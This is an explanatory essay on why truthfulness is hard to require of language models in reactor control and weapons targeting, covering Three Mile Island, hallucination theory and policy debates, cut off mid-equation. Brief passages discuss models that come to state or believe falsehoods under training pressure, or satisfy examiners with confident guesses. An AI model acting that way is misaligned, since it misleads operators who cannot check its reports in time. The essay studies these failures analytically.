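# AI in weapons, nuclear plants and other safety-critical roles: why truthfulness is hard to require

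## What a truthfulness requirement means in a safety-critical role

A system is safety-critical if its failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. Examples include reactor shutdown equipment, flight controls and weapons. Companies and governments now propose to give some of this work to language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act through software tools. Under a truthfulness requirement, a model can be used this way only if its reports about the plant or the target are true, or true often enough that people can safely act on them. Engineers already set similar requirements for gauges and panel lamps, and an accident in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why.

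### The lamp at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which take heat out of the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system climbed, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing its coolant.

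The misleading instrument was an indicator light. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Other readings also misled the staff. The vessel holding the core had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The staff judged its level from a neighbouring tank, the pressurizer, and assumed that a high level there meant the core was covered. They turned off the reactor coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and cut the flow of emergency cooling water from about 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100 to keep the pressurizer from filling completely. Both actions fitted the readings but were wrong for the reactor. The core lost its cover of water, overheated and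 partly melted. At full flow, the emergency system would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

The lamp was one of several causes. The NRC attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors, and says the small radioactive release had no detectable effect on anyone's health. But the lamp was specific enough to fix. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, now requires the reactor applications it covers to provide "direct indication of relief and safety valve position" in the control room. Neighbouring clauses require an unambiguous indication of inadequate core cooling and an automatic indication of which safety systems are bypassed and which can operate. EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, set out to evaluate one way to tell whether a relief valve is really open, using acoustic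 sensors fixed to the valve or the pipe beside it. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a tightly shut one, so the sensor responds to the valve itself.

People who run dangerous equipment rarely see what they are controlling, so they act on reports. The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 could not see the stuck valve or the reactor core, and people in a headquarters cannot see inside a building several hundred kilometres away. A language model placed between the instruments and the operators would be another source of reports, but it would compose them in fluent sentences from whatever it had received or learned.

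### Truthfulness, honesty, hallucination and calibration

In everyday speech "truthful" and "honest" are nearly the same word. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them, and add a third property, by comparing an AI system's statements with its beliefs and with the world:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
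- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest system's statements match its beliefs, so it is truthful if all those beliefs are true, but it will state falsehoods where they are false. "Belief" is a loose word for software. Evans and colleagues would ascribe to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. For practical purposes, honesty means saying what one's internal information supports, even if that information is wrong. The lamp at Three Mile Island is a crude example, because it correctly displayed the signal wired into it, but that signal did not match the state of the valve.

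Nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong, so in *Truthful AI* Evans and colleagues propose a lesser standard, which is to avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a statement counts as negligent depends on the information the system had, what contemporary AI can understand of the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. This seems a fair rule for deciding when to penalise somebody, but it suits a reactor less well, because an excusable falsehood can lead to the core being uncovered just as a negligent one can. Safety-critical users need a limit on how often false reports occur for any reason. *Truthful AI* leaves room for such a limit, since it lets the acceptable likelihood of falsehood vary with the context.

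Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs that never says anything is truthful, honest and undeluded by the definitions above. They therefore want a second quality alongside truth, and describe the two with terms from logic. A system is sound if whatever it states is true, and complete if it would state any truth when asked. Their proposed standard covers soundness and almost always leaves the system free to say nothing. In a control room, however, silence can hurt an operator. Operators at Three Mile Island lacked information they needed because there was no water-level gauge.

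Hallucination is the common name for the way language models fail to be sound. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for plausible but false statements that a model generates. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and got three different titles, all stated confidently and all wrong. Plausible falsehoods are dangerous in a plant because "relief valve closed", in the expected place and format, gives an operator no reason to look again, as a garbled reading would. Evans and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A hallucination needs no such selection, but that doesn't make the operator who reads it any better off.

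Calibration concerns confidence. A model is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives a probability p, a share p turn out to be true:

P(statement is true | stated confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, about nine hundred of every thousand statements it makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. *Truthful AI* places calibration under "broad truthfulness", a wider ideal that also includes clarity and not misleading people with true statements, and which Evans and colleagues set aside as too vague to enforce. Calibration can at least be measured, but it is a weak property by itself. Suppose relief valves of a certain type close properly 98 times in 100. A model that reports "98 per cent likely to be closed" after every opening, without consulting any instrument, is perfectly calibrated, but it will give the same reassuring answer when a valve sticks open.

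### Four demands

For a model that reports on a relief valve, "be truthful" comes apart into four demands:

1. Correctness: when the model reports the valve closed, the valve is closed.
2. Calibration: when the model puts the chance at 95 per cent, it is right about 95 times in 100.
3. Honesty: the report reflects what the model's own information supports, so that a pressure reading which points to an open valve is not smoothed over.
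4. Verifiability: somebody else can check the report, against the valve or against the records behind it, in time for the check to matter.

A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The 98-per-cent model above is calibrated but useless. A model might be correct on every test its developers set while ignoring contrary evidence that happened not to matter on those tests, and this failure of honesty stays hidden until the evidence does matter. A report can also be correct, confident and honest but give the operator no grounds for relying on it, because nobody can tell it apart from a hallucination.

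Correctness and honesty differ most in how to verify them. Checking whether a statement is true means comparing it with the world, but checking whether it is honest means comparing it with what the model believes, and Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for an arbitrary system. A developer who wanted to evade the check could build a model too opaque to have identifiable beliefs. Training could push a model the same way without any ill intent, if being free to state falsehoods earned it more reward. When several models work together, one might sincerely repeat what the others know to be false, as a company spokeswoman might do for her colleagues. If training rewards a false statement and also enforces honesty, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. For these reasons they would set standards for truthfulness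 first and treat certificates of honesty as a supplement.

That ordering works best where somebody can look up the answer, but in safety-critical work the answer often arrives too late. Nobody could inspect the core of Unit 2 while it was overheating, and people may learn what a building contained only after the strike. When nobody can check the report against the world in time, people have to trust that the model is passing on what its information supports. That property is the hardest to check, which is much of the reason truthfulness is difficult to require in these roles.

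### The ladder of roles

The harm a false report can do depends on what stands between the report and the equipment. The proposed roles fall into four levels, from least to most direct: drafting and search, advice to a person who decides, supervisory control above ordinary controllers, and direct actuation. Two invented cases can be considered at each level. In the reactor case, the model falsely reports that a relief valve is closed. In the targeting case, it falsely reports that a building where families live is a command post.

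When a model is used for drafting or search, people read its text some time before anyone acts on it. Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of the night's maintenance log, and the model writes that technicians confirmed a valve was closed, when the log records only the command to close it. The day shift then starts work believing that someone checked the valve. Or suppose an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted messages, and the model calls a building a command post, though none of the messages describe it that way. The summary is filed, and weeks later an officer finds the claim there, where it looks like any other piece of intelligence. Several readers have had a chance to catch the error, but each was further from the original messages than the last.

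A model that advises a person who formally makes the decision is a decision-support system. In a nuclear plant, the model might tell the operator that an open valve is closed and the pressurizer is overfilling, and recommend less emergency water. Operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water in 1979 after an indicator lamp misled them in the same way about a valve. In a military setting, an officer might get a recommendation to strike a building, with a confidence figure and a few minutes to decide, while other recommendations wait. Whether the operator or officer catches an error depends on what other information they can see and whether they have time to look at it.

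In supervisory control, the model sets goals and ordinary controllers carry them out. The model concludes that the valve is closed and the core well covered, and lowers the set point for emergency flow. The flow controller then holds the lower value precisely. Nothing downstream is broken, so there may be no equipment alarm. In the targeting case, the model assigns drones to areas and decides which sites they must avoid. It removes the building from the protected list, and the drones' own guidance no longer avoids it.

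Direct actuation also removes the controllers' separate goals. The model's output shuts the injection valve or releases the weapon. In the military case, this would be an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. The false statement is implicit in the action and may never appear in words, so people may discover it only when they examine the damage.

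Nuclear operators use language models mainly to search and draft plant documents, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence and support planning. Narrower models trained to recognise objects in images have a more direct role in weapons, and some attack drones use them to steer through the last stretch of flight.

### How a language model comes to make its statements

Developers begin with a huge amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty,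 and repeats this process through all of the text.

That procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. According to OpenAI, the training text carries no true/false labels, and the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Spelling and the closing of brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors there disappear as models grow. An arbitrary and rarely mentioned fact, such as a pet's birthday, cannot be predicted from patterns. Much of what a plant operator needs to know is of this kind, such as the set point of one particular valve or what a technician replaced last Tuesday. Developers can supply such facts as documents or live readings alongside the question, so the model does not have to recall them, but it must still interpret them correctly and detect when one is missing.

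Further training works by reward. The model produces many answers to the same question, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so it encourages truth only as far as the scores reflect it. Evans and colleagues contrast a reward for clicks, which may select for attractive falsehoods, with a reward for answers that human evaluators judge to be true. The second is plainly better, but it trains the model on the evaluators' judgement, including any mistakes.

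A narrow learned model is simpler to test than a language model. To build an image classifier, people label thousands of pictures "truck", "bus" or "launcher", and training penalises each wrong label directly. The finished model picks from a fixed list, so testers can count its wrong picks. A learned flight controller turns airspeed, attitude and a few other measurements into movements of the control surfaces. It makes no statements, so testers only need to check whether the aircraft does what it should. Both kinds of model can still fail under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of launchers in the desert may not recognise one under snow. But testers can at least specify what goes in and what can come out. They cannot list a language model's possible falsehoods in advance, because it accepts any text and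 can produce any text in reply.

Military systems can also combine a classifier with a language model. For example, the classifier might label a vehicle as a launcher with 60 per cent confidence, and the language model might then write in an officer's summary that a launcher is parked beside the school, without mentioning the confidence figure.

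## Three positions on giving AI models such roles

People disagree about how much a model should be allowed to do in these roles, from drafting to controlling equipment directly. Some would keep generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, out of weapons and other safety-critical systems until the science improves. Others would let a model propose actions as long as something simpler and better tested can stop the harmful ones. A third group would put models into service and judge them against the people who do the job now. All three groups accept that today's models sometimes produce falsehoods.

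### Exclude generative AI for now

Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, argues that governments and non-governmental organisations should prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon, whether the model runs on the weapon or at a distance from it. Mary Cummings is a professor of engineering at George Mason University, and she made the case in a position paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She applies it to every other safety-critical system too. A model that only advises does not escape the ban, because she thinks generative AI is unready for weapons even as an assistive tool. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

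1. Decisions made under great uncertainty need judgement that goes beyond trained skills and stored rules.
2. Generative AI cannot reliably supply that judgement, and its hallucinations add to the uncertainty.
3. Nobody can yet predict when a hallucination will occur or how serious the error will be.
4. Human supervisors cannot make up for this in combat, where time is short.
5. Generative AI should therefore stay out of these systems until people can predict its hallucinations and test it properly.

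The first premise rests on four levels of reasoning, which Cummings illustrates with a drone. The lowest is skill, such as keeping the aircraft in balanced flight, which an autopilot does with sensors and feedback loops. The next is following rules, such as staying inside a set area or photographing certain sites. Uncertainty is greater here, since cloud may hide a site. The third level, knowledge-based reasoning, is needed when no stored rule fits and the drone must form its own plan. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, delays kept its remote supervisors from stepping in, and the US Air Force lost the aircraft. A drone capable of knowledge-based reasoning could have changed course, height or speed.

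The highest level is expertise, where there is no obvious solution and much of what matters is unknown. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq put up an English-language sign outside a plant identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and maintained that the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons facility. People still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Anyone deciding on the strike had to ask whether the plant had ever made baby milk or weapons, whether Iraq could have converted it from one to the other, and why the sign was in English.

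Ordinary automation and narrow learned models handle skills and rules well enough that companies and armed forces routinely fly drones. According to Cummings, no drone can do the two higher kinds of reasoning, so people supervise them remotely. Language models seem able to supply this reasoning because they write fluently about almost anything, and she complains that developers treat them as a plug-in substitute for a brain.

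The figures she uses to show that they cannot fill it are out of date. Most concern GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the studies she cites, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 per cent of attempts without significant human help, and found a route in 10.3 per cent of cases, or 14.7 per cent with a visual aid. It hallucinated at an estimated rate of 28.6 per cent in scientific writing and 58 per cent in legal analysis. Later models plan, calculate and write code far better, so these figures are weak evidence of what a model can do in 2026.

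Her third premise still holds without them. Suppose a model makes one false statement in a thousand, and nobody can tell beforehand which one it will be. An operator must then check all thousand or accept the risk that any of them is false, and a long run of correct answers makes checking feel pointless. Greater capability also doesn't supply missing facts. A much better model than GPT-4 would still have lacked information about what was inside the Iraqi plant, and the safety of its advice would have depended on whether the advice included that caveat.

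One part of Cummings's argument needs correcting, because a trained neural network need not give different outputs every time it runs. She says neural networks do, and contrasts them with symbolic AI systems, which follow written rules and give the same output for the same input. A network's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so the same input leads to the same probabilities for the next token. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because the surrounding software picks each token at random according to those probabilities, and an operator can set it to pick the most likely token every time. Small differences may remain because processors can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, but engineers can remove those as well.

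Repeatability does not protect the families in a building if a model labels it a command post every time. The hard part is using a model's answers to old inputs to predict what it will do with a new one. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. Cummings charts uses of AI by safety criticality and non-determinism, and puts generative AI in weapons in the worst corner. Her case is at least as strong if it rests on unpredictability instead of non-determinism, and she allows that the second axis could show a measure of uncertainty.

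Her evidence from self-driving cars does not depend on GPT-4. These cars use learned models, generally not language models, to turn camera, radar and laser readings into steering and braking. In March 2023 a car operated by the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but the software did not correctly identify a vehicle made of two hinged sections and effectively filtered out the rear one. Missed objects account for about 10 per cent of the crashes in US federal data. Cummings believes that roughly twice as many happen because the car detects something that is not there and brakes hard, and the vehicle behind hits it, though nobody knows the exact number. Researchers have blamed these false detections on shadows, low sun, partly hidden objects and overconfident software, but have not agreed on a cause.

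Other crashes happened in situations that a person would find easy. When a truck driver misjudges a tight turn and needs to reverse, a human driver waiting behind would back up to make space. Several self-driving cars stayed where they were, and the trucks hit them. Companies have responded with remote operations centres, whose staff step in when a car makes a wrong decision or cannot make one. Cummings argues that weapons face far greater uncertainty than cars do and leave less time for anyone to step in.

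The cars do show that a learned system can go through years of development and still fail in ways its makers did not foresee. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous such systems are overall. A supporter of fielding AI weapons would want to know whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers over the same distance, and that can't be determined by counting the crashes that had a particular cause.

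Cummings sets two conditions for lifting the ban. The first is a method that reliably predicts when a hallucination is likely and how large the error will be, which she wants a well-funded national programme to develop. For example, if a car's vision system saw phantom objects mostly in tunnels because of the shadows, its headlights could brighten there. She does not require eliminating hallucinations, because she considers that impossible. The second condition is a science of testing and certification for learned models, including physical test ranges where developers can expose a system to rare situations in a controlled way. By her count, generative AI went from its founding paper to a commercial product in six years, with no military development, whereas military drones had 30 years of research and development before the Predator entered service in 1995. She sets no numerical threshold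 for either condition, so people who accept both could still disagree about whether a particular model meets them.

Cummings (2026) has since put the conclusion more mildly, calling in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* for strict governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons "rather than outright bans". But that recommendation covers all AI weapons, and she still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for them.

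### Anthropic's narrower line and Khlaaf's objection

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would exclude far fewer uses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, during a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely. He argues that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power such weapons, that without oversight the weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops, and that the guardrails they need do not exist. Anthropic refuses this use because it will not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians. It also refuses mass domestic surveillance, mainly on grounds of civil liberty.

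Amodei explicitly limits the refusal to the present. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too, so better reliability and working guardrails would remove his stated objections. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on the reliability of these systems, but the department had not accepted. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations.

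Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for ethical AI use, thinks this line is in the wrong place. Often the only difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is that a person approves the strike, and automation bias is likely to affect that person. So if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she argues, they are too unreliable for targeting advice as well. She would hold both to the reliability that defence and other safety-critical systems have long had to demonstrate. Khlaaf also says the models are often about 50 per cent accurate, but she doesn't name a task or a model, and her argument doesn't depend on the figure.

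Khlaaf's inference does depend on human reviewers catching few of the model's errors. Suppose a model wrongly labels a building a command post in 10 of every 200 recommendations. If the officers reviewing them catch nine of the 10 errors, one gets through. If they catch only one, nine get through, and the advisory system is almost as dangerous as an autonomous weapon built on the same model. Khlaaf's inference is sound in the second case. In the first, Anthropic can defend a distinction between advisory systems and autonomous weapons, though the advice might still fall short of her safety-critical standard. Amodei's statement includes no estimate of how many errors supervisors catch.

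Legal scholars and defence officials have raised similar worries. Villar (2026) objects in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that the company's line seems to make human authorisation the central safeguard. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who led the Pentagon's early push into AI, does not oppose autonomous weapons, but he warned in 2019 that the real danger was a computer that digests intelligence and tells people when to fire weapons, especially nuclear missiles (Breaking Defense, 2019). Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he worries most about generals trusting their dashboards too much.

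### Let the model propose and limit the harm

The second position treats a language model like the other parts engineers often have to use that sometimes fail, and arranges the rest of the system so that a failure does not hurt anyone. Its first premise is that harm comes from what equipment does, so a false statement is harmless if nothing dangerous follows from it. The second is that a program can often detect a dangerous action without checking whether the model's reasons for it are true. For example, a validator can refuse to close an injection valve below a certain flow, whatever the model outputs about the relief valve. The third premise is that such a program can be short and fixed enough to test thoroughly, and that an interlock behind it can be simpler still. It follows that a model may propose actions wherever these checks keep the chance of harm acceptably low, even if nobody can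 show that the model is truthful.

Researchers have tried the arrangement in process control, with a model proposing and a validator checking, and national cyber agencies have issued guidance on AI in industrial plant that also calls for safeguards around the model. For a system with one validator and one interlock, the chance that a proposal ends in harm is:

P(harm) = P(harmful proposal) × P(validator passes it) × P(interlock fails to stop it)

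Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful, the validator passes one harmful proposal in 100, and the interlock misses one in 1,000 of those that reach it. Harm then follows one proposal in 10 million. But the rates for the validator and interlock have to describe cases in which the model has already gone wrong, and the checks may also be least reliable in those cases. If a broken sensor misleads the model, and the validator and interlock read the same sensor, both may let the action through almost every time. The chance of harm is then close to one in 100, about the same as without the checks.

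Three Mile Island shows that choosing the right limit is also difficult. A rule against reducing emergency water while core cooling was in doubt would have protected the reactor, whatever the valve's lamp indicated. But a designer who trusted the pressurizer level, as the operators did, could have written a rule that automatically cut the emergency water whenever the pressurizer was nearly full, repeating the operators' mistake.

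Armed forces have long put limits of this kind on autonomous weapons. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes several. The weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it. Their designers also restrict the area and duration of the search. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and could release a torpedo at a hostile submarine without further human decision. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the waters where it operated, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Patriot and Aegis air defences have an automatic mode in which they select and engage targets, but operators can take back control.

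Much of the CAPTOR mine's safety came from its location, because no civilians would have been nearby if its sonar had misclassified a sound. A target library protects people less well on land, because the weapon must still identify objects correctly. LOCAAS, a small American flying weapon designed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting something else was too high, especially as the search area or flight time increased.

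Some newer safeguards also have to interpret sensor data. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes warning systems that use swarms of sensors and analysis of people's behaviour to detect passing civilians. The systems also check for the symbols displayed on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Such a system gives a second chance to detect the family in the building, but somebody has to show that it detects civilians reliably, and it may miss them for the same reason as the first system.

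The second position would be much less appealing if the most serious harms turned out to be ones that no simple rule can describe. Reactor designers can write down temperature and flow limits, but a limit on military targets may depend on whether a building is a command post, which the model may have got wrong. Evidence that models and their checks tend to fail together would also count against this position. If the limits mostly blocked useful actions and rarely stopped harmful ones, that would be a reason to loosen them.

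### Field the models and compare them with people

People make deadly mistakes too, and supporters of the third position think it is wrong to hold models to a standard that no human crew meets. They also take into account the harm caused by waiting to use models in these roles.

The current Pentagon leadership is most concerned about the risks of waiting. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, presented its January AI strategy as a way to speed up American military dominance in AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, argues that rivals are also adopting AI, that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the side that learns and adopts fastest will win. He concludes, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means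 how well an AI system does what people intend.

Hegseth also wants the models to be truthful. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez reports a speech in which Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and lawfully. He contrasted these with AI shaped by social and political aims, so he seems to have meant freedom from that kind of bias more than a low error rate. In the same speech he described barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks and announced a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. Some of those requirements may well be needless, but testing is also how anyone would learn whether a model is truthful, so a department that cuts it back has less evidence that its models are.

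Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argues from specific emergencies. In one, which Pirate Wires recounts, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night while troops sleep, and an AI-assisted laser could destroy the drones. In another, hypersonic missiles leave defenders 90 seconds to act, which is too little time for a person to respond. Michael said Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for such cases. According to SecurityWeek, he considered exceptions unworkable because he could not predict every way the department might use AI over the next 20 years.

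Both emergencies are good arguments for automatic defence but weaker ones for giving the decision to a language model, since Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for large raids since the 1980s. The targets are also incoming weapons, which are much easier to tell apart from civilians than people in a building are. Khlaaf rejects the appeal to speed more broadly. She called it a cover for indiscriminate targeting, given how inaccurate she considers the models, in remarks the AI Now Institute republished from a report on American planning of air attacks on Iran.

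Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reach a conclusion similar to the Pentagon's, arguing from the limits of human operators. Their essay *AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) starts from the premise that the models in autonomous weapons are often too sophisticated for even the best-trained operators to supervise. Armed forces also plan to use these weapons in great numbers, at a speed and complexity that rule out meaningful intervention. Combat adds stress, time pressure and broken communications. Elbaum and Panter conclude that people will not really be in control once fighting starts, so armed forces should build trust in their models during peacetime and then let them work without excessive human intervention.

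Cummings calls Elbaum and Panter's essay wildly optimistic, but she agrees that people cannot supervise these weapons properly in combat. Khlaaf also agrees, at least about people who approve a machine's recommendations. Elbaum and Panter treat this failure of supervision as a reason to stop depending on the supervisor. Their conclusion requires evidence, gathered before a war, that a model will behave well during it. Cummings believes that nobody yet knows how to obtain such evidence, and if she is right, the failure of supervision is a reason to leave the model out. Elbaum and Panter's conclusion would lose its support if peacetime trials proved a poor guide to wartime behaviour, or if supervisors turned out to catch most errors.

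Work argues in his CNAS paper that AI could identify targets better than people in some settings, such as air defence. He writes that misidentifying targets is the biggest cause of unintended attacks, that it was behind about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those misidentifications. He also argues that automation has already made weapons more accurate. Half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average.

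That history shows weapons becoming better at hitting the point somebody chose. It offers less support for the claim that machines will choose targets better, because an accurate bomb will also hit a building that someone has wrongly labelled as a target. Robert Work, then vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), was careful not to overstate this claim. He called it a "hypothesis" that there was a moral duty to pursue, as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The NSCAI's final report likewise states only that better target recognition has the potential to reduce civilian casualties.

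Work also thinks a rule requiring human supervision at every step could make war more dangerous. One American weapon releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition selects a target within seconds. Supervising them all would take 40 operators. Under such a rule, commanders might instead use unguided weapons, which need no supervision after release and kill more bystanders. Work would still have a person decide whether to begin an attack and keep people responsible for the result.

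Cummings concedes to her opponents that fielding a learned system also reveals faults its developers would otherwise miss. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was in self-driving cars until data came in from cars on the road, and she thinks simulation alone could probably never make a generative system ready for use in weapons. Her objection is that people would bear the risk while the system matured. US states have let the public share their roads with experimental cars, but she thinks no similar bargain could justify trying out weapons on people. She proposes physical test ranges instead, although a range can contain only the situations that somebody thought to build.

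Anyone who defends the third position by comparing machines with people has to accept the result if the machines do worse. Work's hypothesis would be refuted by a record of models misidentifying more targets than human crews in the same conditions. He cites the decision not to field LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon will give up a weapon it considers too risky. Hegseth's case depends on a balance of risks, so it would weaken if unreliable models harmed American forces more than delay would. In both cases, someone would have to count the models' errors after fielding, including those that an opponent or a destroyed building makes hard to discover.

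### Where the positions part

Five questions account for most of the disagreement:

1. Can training stop a model from stating falsehoods? Khlaaf considers hallucination inherent in generative models, and Cummings thinks nobody can eliminate it. Amodei treats unreliability as a limit of present technology that research could reduce. If training made false statements very rare, or taught models to abstain whenever they were likely to be wrong, the case for exclusion would lose much of its force.
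2. Can training make a model report what its supervisors cannot check? Nobody could have marked a model's answer about the Iraqi factory before the strike. A model that had learned only to satisfy its examiners might give an officer a confident guess, while an honest one would disclose how little it knew.
3. Can testing or proof show the required reliability? Cummings demands a new science of testing before anyone uses these models in weapons. Elbaum and Panter need peacetime evidence that holds in war. The two camps could come closer if they agreed on what a sufficient test would look like.
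4. Can engineered limits make the model's truthfulness less important? The second position depends on a yes. The answer may differ between a reactor, where designers can state many of the dangerous conditions in numbers, and a city, where the identity of a target is itself in doubt.
5. Do human supervisors catch false outputs, and do they err less themselves? Anthropic's distinction between advice and autonomous weapons assumes that they catch a good share of the errors, and Khlaaf doubts it. Work's hypothesis turns on the second half of the question, because a model with a troubling error rate could still be an improvement on a tired crew with a worse one.

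## Can training stop a model from stating falsehoods?

Training has made false statements rarer, but the best models of 2026 still answer many hard questions wrongly when they could have abstained. The causes differ between the two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text, and some facts follow no pattern it could learn. In post-training, developers reward good answers, and their usual marking schemes favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues analyse both stages in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of an analysis that OpenAI published in 2025.

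### Errors that accurate training text would not prevent

Suppose a model is asked which of a plant's 100 identical valves a technician replaced last Tuesday. Only one of the 100 possible answers is right, but all of them are equally good English. Kalai and colleagues show that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that cannot tell the right answer from the other 99 will write wrong ones.

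To make the comparison exact, they define a test in which the model must classify texts as valid or not. Half the examples are valid texts from the training data, and half are errors picked at random from everything plausible but false. Any language model can take this test, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise to reject it. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model, and any training data free of errors,

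err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid" test that it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and its training data each assign to the texts the model accepts.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes this error at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also reject valid texts, to which it has given very little probability. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability on the texts it rejects as the training data do. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|,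 so the rest goes to errors.

In the valve example, a model that knows nothing about the repair gives each valve a probability of 1/100, just below the threshold of 1/99. It therefore rejects all 100 answers, correctly for the false ones and wrongly for the valid one, and fails half of the test. With δ at zero, by the inequality, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/99, or about 99 per cent, which matches the error rate of choosing among the 100 valves at random.

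Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the training penalty. A model that never errs on facts it could not learn must have a large δ. Such a model can still be calibrated in its stated confidence, which δ does not measure. For example, a model that says "I don't know" far more often than its training text did has a large δ, but it can still be right 95 times in 100 when it claims to be 95 per cent sure.

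For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into an estimate that somebody could calculate from the training data. They use an idea of Alan Turing's for estimating, from a sample, the chance that the next item will be something new. That chance is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that appeared exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, the text has probably left out many others, and the model has no way to know those. A model could memorise every birthday it saw and still get the missing ones wrong. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

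err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

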